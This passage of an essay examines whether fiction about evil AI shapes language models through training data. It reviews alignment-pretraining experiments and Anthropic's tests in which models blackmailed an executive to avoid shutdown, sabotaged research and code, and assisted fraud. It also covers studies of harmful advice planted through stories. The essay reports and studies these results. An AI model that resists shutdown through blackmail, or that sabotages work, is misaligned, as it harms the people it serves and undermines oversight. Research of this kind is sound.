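More recent research suggests that warning people about human extinction, the threat most common in films, is a poor way to get them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group, and messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people. The test didn't measure the influence of fiction, and a message about extinction need not mention a robot, but the result casts some doubt on the idea that decades of stories about killer machines have primed the public to demand action against them.

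Jobs were also a leading worry in a 2026 survey by King's College London, though people hardly need stories like *R.U.R.* to make them worry about their wages. According to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, two-thirds of the public wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development, and more than half supported funding retraining with a tax on companies that replace workers with AI.

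## The stories as training data for AI models

Stories about dangerous machines may also affect AI models directly, because developers train them on huge collections of text that include fiction, reviews of it and arguments about it. Some researchers worry that a model could learn from this text how "an AI" behaves, and then behave that way. Alexander Turner, who had earlier proved that keeping options open is useful for most goals, called this possibility *self-fulfilling misalignment* in a 2025 essay.

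### How a model could learn the part

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. To predict well, it has to learn facts about the world and how different kinds of characters tend to act. For example, if an astronaut in a story tells the ship's computer that he is about to switch it off, a good model will predict that the computer is likely to resist.

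A model at this stage can continue almost any text, in anyone's voice. Later training turns it into an assistant. Developers give it examples of good replies, then have it produce its own and strengthen the ones that people or automatic checks score highly. The hypothesis is about what remains from the first stage:

1. The pretraining text describes how AIs behave, often badly.
2. The model learns to expect that behaviour from any character who is an AI.
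3. Later training casts the model as an AI assistant.
4. In a situation that later training did not cover, and that resembles a scene from the text, the model does what it has learned to expect of an AI.

A model could act this way without wanting to survive or resenting anyone.

### Changing what a model learns about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the hypothesis by training versions of a small model that differed mainly in their training material about AI. Each version had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from about 500 billion tokens of web text, then another 50 billion of mostly higher-quality text.

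For one version, the researchers removed about 9 per cent of the pretraining text by filtering out documents that discussed AI or portrayed hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000. For others, they kept everything and added documents written by language models, in which an AI faces a risky choice and takes either the bad option or the good one. The added documents included imitation research papers, news articles, science-fiction passages and film summaries, and made up about 1 per cent of the training text.

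The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The first set of questions came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the second came from textbooks. The added documents covered only the situations in the first set. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned answer.

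| Material about AI | First set | Second set | First set, after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Misaligned AI added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Well-behaved AI added only at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent, so the ordinary model's 45 per cent shows little preference either way. That model was also the most inclined to pick an answer by its position. The researchers averaged over both answer orders, so this habit would pull its score towards 50 and may account for some of the gap between 45 and 31. The 74 per cent is better evidence that documents about bad AI can make a model choose badly, and the fall to 9 per cent or less shows that documents about good AI can make it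 choose better.

Surprisingly, after later training, the model with documents about misaligned AI throughout its training did better than the ordinary one, at 27 per cent against 35. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model familiar with bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But when they added such documents only at the end, the model did worse than the ordinary one, at 46 per cent. Nobody has a good explanation for why the timing matters.

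These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the researchers had the resources to train each version only once. They could not test whether a model that picks the bad answer would also carry out the bad action.

### The blackmail tests

The hypothesis became widely known because of a test of Claude Opus 4. In May 2025, *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the model often turned to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Anthropic later ran similar tests on sixteen leading models from several companies.

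In the best-known version, the model manages email at an invented company. The messages show that an executive named Kyle Johnson is about to shut it down and is having an affair. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

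These rates don't show how often models blackmail people in ordinary use, because the testers gave the model a goal, a threat and the means to blackmail someone. They also wanted a memorable result, and Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said that the point was to have "something to describe to policymakers". The scene therefore resembled a thriller by design, which makes it a good place to look for behaviour learned from thrillers.

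A year later Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's explanation in *Teaching Claude Why*. They considered three possible causes: later training had mistakenly rewarded something like blackmail, training for other skills had caused the behavior as a side effect, or safety training had left a gap. They now think the gap was "largely responsible". Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, and almost none of it showed an AI working alone with tools such as email. They argue that in this unfamiliar setting the model treated its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI. They add that it "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction.

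Researchers have some evidence for the gap. When they added descriptions of tools to the safety exercises, the model's behaviour in the tests improved faster, even though it never needed the tools.

A related test about sabotaging cancer research also suggests that the model was playing a part. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude. Safety training had presumably tied good behaviour to the name Claude, so the training had less effect under another name. But the model still misbehaved often when the AI was called Claude, so the name can't be the whole explanation.

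Experiments with new stories offer only indirect evidence about the role of science fiction. Training a model on 14 million tokens of new stories about AIs that behave well significantly reduced its misbehaviour, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a larger experiment, stories combined with documents about Claude's *constitution*, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and act, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. That fall can't be credited to the stories alone. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

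### How fiction got the blame

Most headlines left out the gap in safety training, including the one in The Next Web and Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). IFLScience's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil* also focused on fiction, and Futurism accused the company of blaming the internet at large.

Anthropic encouraged the idea that stories about evil AI influence how models behave. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* quotes the company's statement on X that the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Anthropic's longer public account, *Teaching Claude why*, is more careful. It says the behaviour came from the pretrained model and that later training failed to discourage it, and it doesn't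 name science fiction as the source.

These statements are compatible because one explains where the behaviour came from and the other explains why nothing stopped it. If a child swears at a teacher, her parents may ask both where she heard the word and why nobody told her not to use it at school. Anthropic was responsible for the failure to stop the behaviour, and could fix that without changing any novels.

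Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is less impressive because the company had trained it on scenes much like the test. The slightly older Sonnet 4.5, also trained on such scenes, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike the training scenes.

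### Does the evidence single out fiction?

Silicon Canals, a technology site, objected that Anthropic's work did not isolate science fiction as the cause of blackmail. The objection is right, and it also applies to the work of Tice and colleagues. Their filter removed text about HAL 9000 along with safety research, news and ordinary discussion of AI, and the documents they added mixed fiction with imitation journalism and science. An essay explaining why a machine might resist shutdown could have had more influence than any novel, because it sets out the reasoning and applies it to AI models by name.

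A remedy doesn't identify a cause, just as aspirin can cure a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. Kutasov and colleagues also improved Claude without fictional AI, by training it on conversations in which a *person* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. In their tests, three million tokens of this advice worked about as well as 85 million tokens of examples built to resemble the tests.

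A model might also arrive at blackmail by reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues print a typical explanation from a model that blackmails Kyle: its goal is to serve American interests, being decommissioned would end its ability to do so, and therefore it must act. This is a simple case of the shutdown problem, and a model could work it out from the goal and the emails. It could equally have learned the argument from a safety paper, or learned about blackmail from stories about people. A model's explanations of its behaviour are not always accurate, so this one doesn't establish how the model arrived at blackmail.

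Tice and colleagues ran the most direct test of fiction as training data. In this extra experiment, they added only stories, including public-domain novels rewritten to give characters such as Huckleberry Finn a loyal AI companion. The stories did much worse than the documents about specific risky choices. The rewritten novels came to about 880 million tokens, more than sixty times the 14 million that helped at Anthropic.

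Several things might explain the difference. Anthropic's stories were about AIs following its constitution, and many narrated how the AI reached its decision, whereas most of a novel is about something other than its AI. Anthropic also used larger models and a different test. In an online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one reader suspected that the more successful documents worked because they were so close to the test questions, and the paper's researchers think this may be the main reason. Kutasov and colleagues say they are still unsure what makes a story helpful.

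None of these experiments involved terraforming. Stories about terraforming machines that harm colonists are rare, so they can make up only a tiny part of any model's training text. Most of these stories also make it clear that the machine has gone wrong. In SciFi-Benchmark, Gemini could usually tell a machine's good decisions from its bad ones in story plots, so a model may learn from such stories that the machine's behavior is wrong, though it may not act on that judgment.

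### Later tests

Researchers have since examined both halves of the hypothesis. *Story Imprinting*, published in September 2026, supports the idea that characters in stories can influence an assistant, even when those characters are human. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 extra training on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the adviser is insulted and responds with subtly harmful advice. After this training, the model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which the user insulted it and in none in which the user was polite. When none of the training stories contained sabotage, the rate with insulting users was 0.9 per cent.

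The model also copied some characters more than others. In another experiment, helpful characters brought up bees when told not to do something, and dismissive characters brought up crows. The assistant was more likely to bring up bees. If the same holds for fictional machines, a polite and attentive one that does terrible things, such as a humanoid in "With Folded Hands", might influence an assistant more than the Terminator. Nobody has tested this, and a few thousand stories at the end of training may have effects that the same stories would not have among billions of other documents.

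Other results suggest that such influence is easy to undo. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a shipping office where an AI assigns crews to trading runs, either by following a charter that shares out the work fairly or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then gave it 8,192 practice cases in which the fair crew was also the cheapest, so the cases favoured neither rule. In new cases where the rules disagreed, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

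The researchers then repeated the experiment after changing 164 of the practice cases, or 2 per cent, to favour the cheapest crew over the fair one. The model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. In conversation it still endorsed the charter about as much as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change. The office is a very simple setting, and the researchers ran most versions only once.

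If this holds more widely, a company can't rely on stories about well-behaved AI to protect a model whose later training rewards something else. OpenAI's training, for example, sometimes rewarded cheating before the attack on Hugging Face. But bad expectations from old novels should be just as easy to override if later training covers the right situations. That fits Anthropic's view that the gap in later training was mostly to blame.

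AI companies have reported different results. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning. OpenAI had followed up Tice's work in March with *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*. According to Baines and colleagues, the effects tended to disappear when OpenAI trained the model to reason, and realistic tests showed no clear improvement. In most of OpenAI's settings, documents about misaligned AI apparently helped about as much as documents about aligned AI. This resembles the odd 27 per cent in Tice's results and suggests that a model may benefit from learning what misalignment is, however the AI in the document behaves.

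*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which newer models sabotaged code and assisted fraud. Helping with fraud is not a standard robot plot, so science fiction is a less obvious source for that behavior.

### Should writers change their stories?

Someone who accepts the hypothesis might ask novelists to write about better-behaved machines, and some evidence supports the idea. Documents about well-behaved AI had large effects in Tice's experiments. A good story can also show why a character refuses to do something, and Anthropic found that including such reasons matters. When it trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI simply declining to misbehave, misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also discussed the AI's values, misbehaviour fell to 3 per cent.

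One writer has very little influence, though. A novel of 100,000 words is roughly 130,000 tokens, or about one part in four million of the text that Tice and colleagues used for pretraining. It would take about 38,000 novels to match the documents they added at that stage. A famous story counts for more because people summarise, review and argue about it online, but those discussions would continue even if every living author began writing different stories.

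Developers can produce millions of documents with a language model, decide when to use them, and choose what to leave out. It seems odd to ask authors to write differently to benefit companies that often used their books without permission. IFLScience reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors over this practice.

Changing the stories would also be a loss for human readers, who may learn from them what can go wrong. The argument for changing them would also apply to safety papers, accident reports and the California lawsuit against OpenAI, which all describe AI systems behaving badly. People need these documents to find and fix the faults.

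Writers who do want to help could keep the danger in their stories. In many of Tice's most effective documents, the AI considers a harmful option and rejects it, and a story in which nothing goes wrong would give a model no example of that. *All Systems Red* already has a scene of an AI rejecting harm, in which Murderbot shoots itself when it is about to lose control and kill its clients.

Some people doubt that developers should plant good examples at all. The online essay *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that more capable models will recognise the stories as fabricated, because nothing else in their training text refers to them, and may come to distrust the people who made them. One reply recommends telling the model that the stories are synthetic and what they are for. It cites a 2025 study in which the reliability of a document's source made little difference to how well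 this kind of training worked. The study doesn't rule out the essay's concern, which is about more perceptive models than those tested, but openness would at least remove the deception that could cause the distrust.
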